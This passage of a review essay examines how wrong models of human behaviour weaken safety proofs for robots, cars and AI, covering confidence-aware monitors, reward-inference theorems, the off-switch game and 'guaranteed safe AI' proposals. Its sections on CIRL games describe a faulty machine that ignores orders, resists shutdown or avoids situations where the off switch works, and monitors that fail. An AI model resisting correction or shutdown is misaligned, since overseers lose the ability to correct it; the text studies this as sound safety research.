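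where Q is the value of an action to her and the sum runs over all her possible actions u′. If the rationality parameter β is zero, she acts at random. If it is very large, she almost always takes the best action.

Designers usually fix β in advance. Fisac and colleagues treat it as unknown and use it to measure how well the model explains what the person is doing. She may be perfectly rational but avoiding a puddle that the robot cannot see. After each action, Bayes' rule updates the robot's belief b about β:

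new b(β) ∝ P(u | x, β) × old b(β).

Suppose a person is walking towards a door, and each step can go forward, left, right or back. A forward step has a value of 0, a sideways step −1 and a backward step −2. The robot considers only two possibilities, β = 3 and β = 0, and starts out 90% sure that β = 3. If β is 3, she steps forward 91% of the time and left 4.5% of the time. If β is 0, she steps in each direction 25% of the time. She then steps left twice.

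| | Belief that β = 3 | Predicted chance that the next step is left |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 7% |
| After one step left | 62% | 12% |
| After two steps left | 23% | 20% |

The predictions spread out quickly here because the robot began only 90% sure that β is 3. Twenty forward steps would have made it almost certain, and it would then take about 15 steps to the left to bring the belief back down to 90%. Fisac and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the belief slightly towards an even spread after each observation, so that old evidence counts for less. The robot then reacts faster, but it never becomes completely sure of its model, even when the person always behaves as predicted.

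The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. They compared a robot that updated β with two that kept it fixed, one at a high value and one at a low value.

- When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three robots performed similarly.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about, the updating robot almost always kept a safe distance. Both of the others came closer to the person and took longer to reach their goal.
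- When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three kept similar distances, but the updating robot was several seconds faster.

Updating β improved safety in one of the three tests. The recorded walkers could not react to the quadcopter, and the method assumes that people do not react to it.

The safety certificate can also understate the risk of a collision. It combines a worst-case bound on how far the quadcopter strays from its planned path with a 1% limit on the probability of a collision. But the robot calculates this probability separately for each moment and uses the largest value as the risk for the whole flight. If a plan had 20 moments with an independent 1% risk at each, the total risk would be about 18%. The real total is probably lower because a person's positions at neighbouring moments are closely related, but it can still be above 1%. Fisac and colleagues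 acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

### Keeping every likely action

Low confidence doesn't always make a robot cautious enough. In the example, a person with β = 0 has only about a one-in-a-million chance of taking ten steps to the left in a row, because a random walker keeps changing direction. A person walking to a goal that the robot doesn't know about could easily take those ten steps. This may be why the robot with a low fixed β came too close to people avoiding the spill.

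The reachability method of Bansal and colleagues handles this case better because it uses probabilities only to decide which actions to consider. With a cut-off of 5%, the method includes a step to the left from the start, and the predicted region includes the place ten steps to the left. A step back has a probability of 2.7% at first, so the method leaves it out. After one unexpected step to the left, that probability rises to almost 10% and the method includes it.

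The researchers also give a condition under which the region covers the person. Every action whose true probability is at least the cut-off must also reach the cut-off under the robot's current belief. The region then contains every place she can reach through such actions. The robot's probabilities can otherwise be wrong, but the condition is still an assumption about how the person behaves, and it does not cover actions she rarely takes.

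Bansal and colleagues also calculated how long a robot takes to regain confidence in its model. Their robot starts by assigning a 90% probability to a person moving at random, when she is actually walking roughly straight ahead. Depending on how straight she walks, the robot takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to assign a 90% probability to the truth, by which time someone crossing a narrow street may have reached the other side.

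### Input that no hypothesis explains

A robot that considers several possible goals or preferences will normally settle on the best of them, even if all are wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) tests for this by estimating β separately for each hypothesis. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every hypothesis, the robot concludes that it does not understand what the person wants. The weights must have the same overall size in every hypothesis, because doubling them all has the same effect as doubling β.

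In their experiments, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's hypotheses were that people might prefer moving efficiently, staying close to the table or staying away from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right preference with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a preference not among the robot's hypotheses, it had low confidence in all three.

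The test can also fail to detect a wrong model. When people were in a different position relative to the arm, some of the paths that kept the cup away from them also kept it away from the laptop. The robot became confident that those people wanted to protect the laptop. It would then have behaved correctly until someone moved the laptop. The opposite mistake occurred when people had to keep the cup close to the table. They lowered it gradually, but the robot's model predicted that they would lower it at once, so single demonstrations looked unclear even though the robot had the right hypothesis. All 12 demonstrations together were enough to identify that hypothesis.

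The researchers used a faster version of the test for people who push the arm to correct it while it moves. The robot calculates how the push changed the features in its model, then finds the smallest push that would have made the same change. If someone pushes hard sideways and the cup moves slightly closer to the table, a much gentler downward push would have brought it just as close. The robot therefore infers that the person probably wanted something else, and learns little from the push. In a test with 12 new participants, this method significantly reduced errors when the correction concerned something outside the robot's model, and made no significant difference otherwise.

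A robot arm can ignore a correction that doesn't fit its human model, or stop and ask about it, but a car has fewer options when a pedestrian's behavior doesn't fit its model.

### A distracted driver at a roundabout

Tian and colleagues used confidence to control a car's worst-case monitor. Their human model is a Stackelberg game in which the other driver either leads or follows. The car updates its belief about her role and β together, and discards any path with a probability below 0.001. It takes the strongest braking, acceleration and steering in the remaining paths as the limits on what she can do, and calculates the unsafe set from them. The limits are narrow and the unsafe set is small when she behaves as expected, but the limits widen towards everything her car can physically do if neither role explains her behaviour.

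The method was tested at a simulated roundabout with a driver who played the game and with a distracted driver who kept the same speed and steering controls whatever the robot car did. The tests also included a version of the method that tracked the driver's role but not how well the model fit the driver.

| Other driver | Monitor | Collision rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game | Worst case | 0 | 23.3 |
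| Plays the game | Full method | 0 | 4.7 |
| Distracted | Worst case | 0 | 42.1 |
| Distracted | Full method | 0 | 41.7 |
| Distracted | Role only, fit not tracked | 25 | 11.3 |

The paper gives the collision rate as 25 percent. Without tracking the fit, the car relied on a model that did not apply to this driver, and it rarely took evasive action. With the full method, it was almost as cautious around her as the worst-case monitor, but still far less cautious around the driver who played the game.

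The researchers ran the worst-case monitor and the full method only 20 times with each driver, and a true collision rate as high as 14% could still produce no collisions in 20 runs. If the role-only version also had 20 runs, it crashed in five of them. The distracted driver was also easy to detect because she never reacted to the robot car.

Another version tracked how well its model fit, but the model assumed that drivers ignore one another. This version never crashed with the driver who played the game, but its override rate was 24.7, slightly higher than the worst-case monitor's. Her reactions to the robot car looked irrational under that model, so the car's confidence in the model stayed low. Confidence monitoring therefore improves efficiency only if the original model is right most of the time.

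### Certifying the cases where inference works

These monitors react to what the person has already done. A belief-space safety filter also accounts for what the machine will learn next. It calculates a safety value for each combination of physical state and belief, so a car may keep approaching a person if it will learn what she is doing in time to brake.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies a simulated car that meets someone crossing the road. The car must infer whether the person is a pedestrian, who crosses at up to 2 metres per second, or a Segway rider, who may reach 8. It guards against each possibility until the probability it assigns to that one drops below 20%. In theory, the car's safety filter guarantees safety if the person's actual movement is always among those the car is guarding against. That condition fails if the car wrongly rules out a Segway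 rider or takes too long to correct its estimate.

Hu tested the filter against a simulated opponent trained to cause failures. The opponent learned to move ambiguously, which kept the car's estimate of its opponent uncertain. The filter was safe in 94.3% of 1,000 trials. A filter that used only physical states was safe in 77.7%, although in theory such a filter should be safe against any opponent within its limits. Both filters used neural networks to approximate a calculation that is too large to do exactly, and approximation errors probably caused many of the failures.

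To certify the belief-space filter, Hu ran 20,000 simulations from starting points with a slightly positive safety value. The car failed in 438 of them, which supports a certified safety level of 97.34% with 99.999% confidence. It failed in 338 of the 475 runs where its inference was wrong at some point (71%), and in 100 of the other 19,525 (0.5%).

Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict, from the starting point, whether the car's inference would stay correct for the next ten seconds. The classifier rejected 4.67% of cases in a separate test. The car failed in 107 of 20,000 new simulations from accepted starting points, and the certified level rose to 99.21%. Inference was still wrong in 101 of those failures.

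The higher figure does not apply to the rejected cases, in which the car must use a more cautious filter or hand control to a human driver. In the earlier trials, the purely physical filter failed 22.3% of the time. If the fallback failed as often in the rejected cases, the limit on the overall failure rate would rise from 0.8% to about 1.8%. That is still lower than the 2.7% from certifying all cases together, but it depends on how the fallback performs in the most difficult cases.

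The certificate also applies only to the opponent used in the simulations. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause fewer failures, which is plausible but unproven. A real person might confuse the car in a way that this opponent never learned. The proof also assumes that the filter's own actions do not change how encounters unfold, which is doubtful if people react to the car.

### When the warning comes too late

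Detecting a poor fit takes time, and the machine keeps moving while it collects evidence. The car from the first section, travelling at 17 mph, needs 5.7 metres to stop. If it needs to see two unexpected steps, each lasting half a second, it travels another 7.6 metres before it starts to react. Faster sensors can help only a little, because a hundred measurements of the same step contain little more information than a few.

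A machine can refit its human model during the encounter, but the safety guarantee then depends on how well it estimates the model's error. In *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya and Liu, 2022), the robot updates its human model at every step and keeps a margin of three standard deviations of its estimated prediction error. The stated safety level of 99.7% holds only if that estimate is correct. When a person suddenly changes her behaviour, the estimate still largely reflects how predictable she was before. The 99.7% figure also assumes that the errors are normally distributed. Under other distributions, as many as 10% of errors could exceed the margin.

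Sometimes there is no early evidence to find. Suppose again that one pedestrian in ten is distracted and steps out with probability 0.02 per time step, while the others never do. If a pedestrian waits for ten time steps, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that she is distracted from 10% to 8.3%. If she is distracted, though, her chance of stepping out is still 2% per time step. Her first unusual action is also the dangerous one, so a monitor that watches for unusual actions cannot warn the car any earlier. In the Zoox recall, too, the other car moved as the software predicted until it stopped.

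The fallback may also be unavailable by the time the machine needs it. A worst-case monitor guarantees an escape only if the car is still outside the worst-case unsafe set. The method of Tian and colleagues is more efficient because it lets the car enter part of that set while the other driver seems predictable. If that driver then stops following the model, the monitor enlarges the unsafe set, and the car may already be inside it. The worst-case proof then no longer rules out a collision, although one is not inevitable. A designer can keep the proof by never letting the car enter the worst-case unsafe set, but this gives up the gain in efficiency.

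Inala and colleagues avoid part of this problem by checking, before every action, that the backup will still work afterwards. Their check assumes that the person will brake when necessary, so it can fail if a driver is distracted. The backup also has to suit the location. Stopping in a highway lane can be more dangerous than driving on, so in one test their robot pulled over instead. In another, it cleared an intersection before braking.

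Hu suggests handing control to a human driver as one option for rejected cases. This requires another human model, in which the driver is alert and has enough time to act. The operator of the Uber test car in Tempe was supposed to take over in this way, but she was looking at her phone.

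## Do proofs that an AI will serve people survive a wrong model of those people?

A machine can avoid hitting a person if it knows where she may go, but serving her also requires knowing what she wants. The machine cannot observe this, so it has to infer a reward function from what she does, using a model of how people turn wants into actions. There are some proofs that such a machine will act in the person's interest, or will let her switch it off, but these also depend on the human model.

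### Where the human model enters

Suppose a driverless taxi offers a passenger a gentle route and a fast route each day, and θ is how much more she values the gentle one. If she is Boltzmann-rational, she picks the gentle route with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If she picks it on 57 days out of 100, the value of θ that makes her choices most likely is 0.28.

In general, the machine has a record of situations s_t and actions a_t. It assumes that a person with reward parameters θ takes action a in situation s with probability π̃(a | s; θ), and it chooses the θ̃ that maximises

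Σ log π̃(a_t | s_t; θ).

The human model is π̃. Suppose the passenger has no preference, but the app always lists the gentle route first and she tends to tap the first option. Then the true θ is 0, but the estimate stays near 0.28 no matter how many rides the taxi records.

This error is harder to find than the ones in earlier sections. An engineer can test a model of pedestrians by comparing its predictions with what pedestrians do. The same test would miss the error in the taxi's model, which correctly predicts that she will pick the gentle route 57% of the time and is wrong only about the reason.

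Learning the human model from the same choices doesn't solve the problem, because a passenger who likes gentle routes and chooses well behaves exactly like one who hates them and always chooses badly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) recounts a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such wrong answers.

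### Two theorems about small errors

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan study whether a nearly correct human model gives a nearly correct reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ. The passenger picks the gentle route 57% of the time, while the model with the true θ predicts 50%, so the divergence is about 0.01.

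The paper's negative theorem applies to continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any human model and any finite set of recorded actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like in every situation, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. Her true θ is near 0, and she behaves as the model predicts, except that she is a billion times more likely than predicted to pick from a tiny interval next to 1. If the interval covers half a trillionth of the range, she picks from it about once in 3,400 choices. The machine sees one choice, which happens to be 1, and infers that θ is near 1.

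This case arises only if the person's quirk affects every recorded action. With more data, her ordinary choices would soon outweigh the odd one. Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

Their positive theorem limits the average squared error:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where θ* is the true parameter and the average divergence is over the situations the person encounters. The theorem requires the probabilities to be strongly log-concave in θ. This means that if we plot the logarithm of any action's probability against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere at least as sharply as −cθ²/2. Such a curve has at most one peak, so two distant values of θ cannot both be best explanations of the same action.

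With unlimited data, the proof is short. Let L(θ) be the average of −log π̃(a | s; θ) over what the person really does. L is lowest at θ̃ and bends upwards at least as sharply as cθ²/2, so

(c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ L(θ*) − L(θ̃) ≤ average KL divergence.

The second step holds because L(θ*) equals the randomness in the person's behaviour plus the divergence, and L(θ̃) cannot be lower than that randomness. This argument needs log-concavity only for the machine's model. The published proof also assumes log-concavity for the true behaviour, and its last step treats an average under the true reward as an average under the inferred reward.

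For the taxi, c is the smallest possible value of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the gentle route. If θ lies between −3 and 3, c is 0.045, and a divergence of 0.01 limits the error to 0.67, compared with an actual error of 0.28. If θ can lie between −10 and 10, the limit rises to 21, which is more than the width of the range, 20. The theorem therefore gives a weak limit when the model allows for people who almost always make the same choice.

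Log-concavity can also fail in simple cases. In a 3 by 3 grid that Hong and colleagues describe, the value of moving up from the centre is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best choice only when θ is below 4 or above 6, so a person who moves up could have a low θ or a high one.

### Tests with simulated and real players

The researchers also tested how the two errors are related. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could walk to a distant goal or stop at a nearer waypoint with a lower reward, and the machine had to infer the value of the goal. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated this chance, and others cared too little about later rewards. Someone who underestimates the risk heads for the goal more readily, so the machine can overestimate how much they value it.

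In the game Lunar Lander, the machine had to infer the landing pad's position from the actions of players who misjudged their engines or were still learning. In all these tests, the reward error was small when the divergence was small.

The theory gives much weaker support for these biases. One of the paper's formulas sets an upper limit on the divergence when a person misjudges how her moves work. With the grid's five actions, a reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the limit is 1,500 if she misjudges the chance of a wrong move by one percentage point, while the divergence in the taxi example, which had a visible bias, was 0.01.

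Ten people then played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate their pooled play. The players often crashed before reaching the pad because they did not allow properly for gravity. As the researchers gradually moved the assumed human model from a near-optimal player to the imitation policy, the reward error fell.

This is encouraging, but every intermediate model was a blend that already contained the right answer. An engineer improving a real model might instead correct one bias and leave another. The "true" human was also a learned imitation of ten people, and the machine had to infer only one number.

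### Which mistakes the inference tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong human models still give a reward that ranks every policy correctly. A wrong Boltzmann model does so only when the error is in its rationality parameter, which only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. If only the best policy has to be right, the Boltzmann model also works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A model that assumes perfect choices works only if it has no errors.

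None of the standard models tolerates an error in the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that even a nearly correct factor can give a ranking of policies that is far from correct, contrary to their expectation. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for the same ranking, to 1, for the opposite ranking. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, no guarantee can keep the error below 0.5.

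Suppose a person gains 980 units of reward for entering a room and loses 1,000 when she leaves one step later. With a discount factor of 0.98, the later loss is worth 980 when she enters, so the two cancel. Adding both to her reward function doesn't change what she does, so a machine that assumes this factor cannot infer from her behavior whether they are there. With a factor of 0.99, the later loss is worth 990, and each visit brings a net loss of 10. A machine that inferred the reward with the first factor and plans with the second might therefore take a detour to avoid the room.

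Small errors in predicted behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. A passenger with θ = 0.02 picks the gentle route 50.5% of the time, and one with θ = −0.02 picks it 49.5%. Skalse and Abate prove that every human model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this kind of weakness, if the set of possible rewards is broad enough. Their scale doesn't measure how much the person cares, so even this tiny change counts as a complete reversal.

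The experiments of Hong and colleagues are consistent with these theorems. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward, including odd rewards for entering and leaving rooms, while the grid worlds had only one unknown number. A designer who can rule out most rewards in advance may avoid the worst errors, but only if the true reward is among those that remain.

### Options the person never considered

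A person's choice shows what she wants only when compared with her other options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she did not notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

The researchers simulated people choosing routes across grids that contained lava. The machine assumed a different list of possible routes from the one each person had, and the researchers measured how much this reduced the reward compared with using the actual list.

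| Where the best route was | How the lists differed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | They partly overlapped | −0.001 |
| Only on the machine's list | The machine's list included all of hers | 0.228 |
| Only on the machine's list | They partly overlapped | 2.059 |

The largest loss in the last row was 24.7. The person had only bad routes and took the least bad one. The machine's list left out her worse alternatives and included shorter routes with less lava, so the machine inferred that she liked long walks through lava. The median loss was zero in every group, so a minority of cases produced the high average. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few.

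In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness or too much optimism. They found that treating these people as rational apart from random mistakes could be worse than ignoring their behaviour. Modelling the right type of bias helped even when the estimate of its strength was only roughly right.

A bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer if the machine models the bias correctly. In one driving example, a rational driver merges the same way whatever speed she prefers, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, a mistake that reveals her preference.

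### From a wrong reward to a loss

An error in the inferred reward harms the person only through the actions the machine chooses. If the inferred value of every plan is within δ of its true value, as in the test for cars described earlier, the plan with the highest inferred value is at most 2δ worse than the best plan. A small error in the reward's parameters does not by itself guarantee such a limit.

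Suppose a passenger gains 1 for each minute saved and loses 1.2 for each hard braking, but the taxi infers a loss of 0.8. Braking hard once to save a minute leaves her 0.2 worse off, but the taxi calculates a gain of 0.2. Doing this once per trip does little harm, but a taxi that finds fifty chances to do it leaves her 10 worse off with the same error in the reward. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments magnify small reward errors, which is why their theorem limits the error in the inferred reward parameters, not the loss from acting on them.

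The distance between two sets of parameters can be misleading in other ways. Skalse and Abate point out that a very small reward function and its negative are close together, although they rank all policies in opposite orders. Multiplying a reward function by a hundred moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies.

A model with a low average error can still lead to harm. Suppose one recorded plan in 10,000 is a disaster worth −90 to the passenger, but the taxi's model scores it at +10 and scores every other plan correctly. The average error is only 0.01. If the best other plan is worth 5, the taxi will choose the disaster every time and leave her 95 worse off per trip. Bakshi and Bose's robot arm failed for a similar reason when a search found plans the recordings had not covered.

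### The off-switch game

A machine that is uncertain about its reward has a reason to let people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) states this idea as a theorem. A machine is considering an action with value U to a person. She knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her either allow it or switch the machine off.

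Suppose a self-driving taxi estimates that a shortcut has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the passenger and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

| Taxi's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Act at once | 2 |
| Wait, if she always decides correctly | 6 |
| Wait, if she is wrong 10% of the time | 5 |
| Wait, if she is wrong 50% of the time | 1 |

According to the theorem, waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person always decides correctly. It is strictly better if the machine also thinks the action could be either good or bad. The machine defers because it expects to learn about U from her decision.

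In the example, the taxi expects its own best guess to be wrong 40% of the time, so it waits as long as it thinks she is wrong less often than that. A taxi that is 95% sure the shortcut is good will wait only if it thinks she is wrong less than 5% of the time. Not waiting can be the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

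They also analyse a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′(U) is how quickly her probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The advantage grows with the machine's uncertainty if her decisions respond to U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to other kinds of human error.

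The machine therefore needs to estimate both how likely its action is to be good and how reliable the person is. In the taxi example, a wrong estimate of her reliability reduces the average payoff only slightly. Suppose the taxi correctly estimates a 95% chance that the shortcut is good, but estimates that she is wrong 10% of the time when the true figure is 1%. It acts without asking and earns 9 on average, when waiting would have earned 9.4.

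Overconfidence about the action does more harm. Suppose the taxi is 99.9% sure its shortcuts are good when half of them are bad, and it correctly thinks she is wrong 1% of the time. It acts at once and earns nothing on average, when waiting would have earned 4.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct, but leave the effects of a misspecified model to later work.

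### When the machine ignores an order

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single wrong sign can remove a machine's incentive to obey. In a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, such as the off-switch game, a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person fully knows.

In Carey's game, the machine chooses between a risky action worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one worth 1. Only the person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the two values are equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programming error makes the machine value the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

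A correct machine that receives an order to take the safe action infers that θ is 1 and obeys. A faulty machine values the risky action at 2 if θ is 0 and at 54 if θ is 1, so it considers that action better in both cases. Although it assumes that the person gives the best order more than 99% of the time, it treats the order to take the safe action as a random mistake and learns nothing about θ from it. It therefore takes the risky action whatever the person orders.

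In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50 each time. Even if she always gives the best order, her average result is −1.05, so she would be better off without the machine. Adding an ordinary off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine also assigns a higher value to the risky action than to shutting down.

If engineers force the machine to obey the switch, the person can achieve an average of 0.9 by always ordering the safe action and switching the machine off if it starts the risky one. But the losses return if the machine can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey also considers rewarding the machine for accepting a shutdown. A large reward makes it shut down when nothing is wrong, while one that exactly compensates it can fail if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit. He argues for a small, separately verified shutdown module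 that works even when the rest of the machine's model is wrong.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers what a person wants from a series of orders and may then disobey. With a correct model, the optimal robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The researchers then gave robots wrong models.

- A wrong estimate of the person's rationality made no difference to a robot that used the maximum-likelihood reward, but it could change the actions of the robot that would be optimal under a correct model.
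- A robot whose model lacked features that the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed.
- A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than it would with the right model, and still learned the correct reward in the end.

A missing feature matters because an order that reflects it can look like a mistake to the robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few. They also propose a test in which the robot obeys for the first ten rounds and checks whether its model, fitted to one order at a time, would have led it to choose the ordered action. If the actions often differ, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In simulations, this test improved the results of robots with missing features.

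Carey describes a fault that such a test would miss. Suppose a machine records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly because she always seems to choose that action, but when it acts on its own, it always does the bad one.

### Later versions of the game

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave, examines three other assumptions in the off-switch theorem. A machine is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The original game lasts one round, but a machine with 99 rounds left has a reason to ignore a shutdown order and propose something else. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down" removes this reason, because she would then order a shutdown only if she expected nothing useful from the machine's other proposals either.

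The other two assumptions are that the person judges correctly and that answering questions is no burden to her. Suppose she is wrong 1% of the time about a single turn and 10% of the time about a whole day's driving. A taxi that is 95% sure of its plans would ask her about the turn but not about the day. It could ask about every turn instead, but each question would be worth only 0.5 to her even if she never made a mistake. If the burden of answering is greater than that, the taxi should act without asking, even though one in twenty of its plans is harmful.

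Freedman and Gleave found that machines in these games usually failed mildly, by waiting or proposing something else, and were unlikely to carry out the action the person had just rejected. This is less reassuring if the reward is wrong, as in Carey's game, where the faulty machine does what the person told it not to do. Gleave replied to Carey that any method can fail if engineers implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others.

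*Human Control* (2023) proves, under a longer list of conditions, that a CIRL machine will shut down when it should. Two of these conditions are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what she has observed. Both are claims about people that an engineer would have to check.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from a machine that maximises its expected reward. Shutting down has a value of 0, but the machine's reward function gives positive values to some states that people consider catastrophic, so in those states it gains more by staying on. The paper separates safety from the performance reward and gives safety priority, so that a mistake in the performance reward cannot outweigh a shutdown order. Such a machine does not need to infer what people want before it obeys them, but it will also obey mistaken orders.

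## What does this mean for claims that an AI system is provably safe?

Several researchers who work on verified cars and reward inference have proposed similar guarantees for AI in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to show that those systems meet the safety standard expected of aircraft and nuclear power plants. They say testing alone cannot show this because testers may miss a serious failure.

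The framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. The AI system can remain a black box because the verifier may check each of its outputs instead of its inner workings. Seshia posed the same problem for a car, with the environment E as the world model and the property Φ as the specification.

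### People in the world model and the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that the world model will often have to include human behaviour. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is highly accurate and open to inspection, since such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They instead propose a nondeterministic model, which lists a set of possible behaviours for each person. The verifier must then prove that the specification holds for all of them.

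The worst-case human model from the first section works for pedestrians because their bodies limit how fast they can move, but nothing comparable limits what people do with advice. Suppose a chatbot's specification forbids any answer that leads to harm, and the world model lets the user do anything with an answer. Even a bread recipe would be forbidden, because the user could burn someone with the hot oven. To allow useful answers, the designer has to exclude some user behaviours from the world model, and that requires evidence about how people behave.

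The specification also depends on people, because someone has to define harm. One option is to learn a reward function from human choices, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many methods for doing this are highly sensitive to their assumptions about people. One wrong human model can therefore affect a guarantee twice. If the taxi infers the wrong preference from the passenger who taps the first option on the list, a proof that it gives her what she wants would still succeed, because the proof would use the inferred preference.

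The paper recommends including uncertainty in the world model and gives a simple example. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

This matches the sharper form of the Hε bound and has the same weakness, that someone still has to find ε.

Some parts of the world model may be more rigorous than others. A system could have a very strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of society, and the weakest part then limits the overall guarantee. If the sensors fail with probability at most one in a billion and the model of society fails with probability at most 1%, the upper bound on the probability that either fails is about 1%.

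Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests, pointing out that a million safe miles of road testing may stop being good evidence if human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars. But a world model fitted to the earlier drivers would be out of date for the same reason.

### Does the proof only move the problem?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues that the framework leaves the hardest step undone. He distinguishes the properties we want, the specification, the implementation and reality, with a gap between each and the next. A proof about a world model still leaves a gap between the model and reality, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". He would rather spend the effort asking directly which threats matter and why they would or wouldn't occur.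 He likes formal verification and would use it alongside other safety methods, but he thinks its advocates claim too much.

One can take the objection further, because many of the worst risks from AI depend on how people react. A chatbot's answer may end up in a private email or a political speech, so its developer cannot know in advance whose reactions to model. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context. Engineers who verify a spacecraft's landing software face a similar gap between correct code and a safe landing, but they have equations for gravity and drag, while AI developers have no comparable equations for people's reactions.

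Supporters reply that a world model can be inexact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. For example, a model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature never reaches 50. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

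Bridge designers can usually rely on an upper limit for pedestrians' weight, without predicting what pedestrians intend. But human reactions can still matter. London's Millennium Bridge swayed when it opened in 2000 because people adjusted their steps to its movement and so pushed it further. The reply is therefore strong where there is a physical limit on what people can do, but weak where the limit has to come from their habits or judgement.

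A second reply is that a guarantee can cover a short period. The developer could deploy the AI system for a limited time and require a new proof before each further period. A monitor would hand control to a simpler backup if observations stopped matching the model. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but the risks add up over successive periods. Renewing the proof lowers the risk only if the system has learned something new about the people around it, and the backup still has to work in the time left after a warning.

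Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is probably their best argument. An engineer can inspect a written model and see that it leaves out pedestrians who turn back, whereas the same gap in a set of tests may go unnoticed. But tests with real people have the advantage that people may do things the tester hadn't thought of.

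The argument that adequate world models must be possible is less convincing. The reasoning is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, an accurate model of the world must be achievable. But someone who wants to manipulate people needs to know only one message that works on one person, and that knowledge doesn't give a verifier the limit it needs on what any message could do to anyone.

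Some supporters think the approach suits well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, and is unpromising for chatbots. Within that narrower scope, the two sides disagree less about human behavior than about how many valuable uses of AI don't depend on it.

### Proofs get cheaper, but evidence about people does not

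In 2024, proving even simple properties of software took a great deal of specialised labour, and Dalrymple and colleagues hoped AI would take over much of it. AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of major mathematical conjectures, which makes the labour of finding a proof a much weaker objection but does not affect Hatfield-Dodds's argument about the model.

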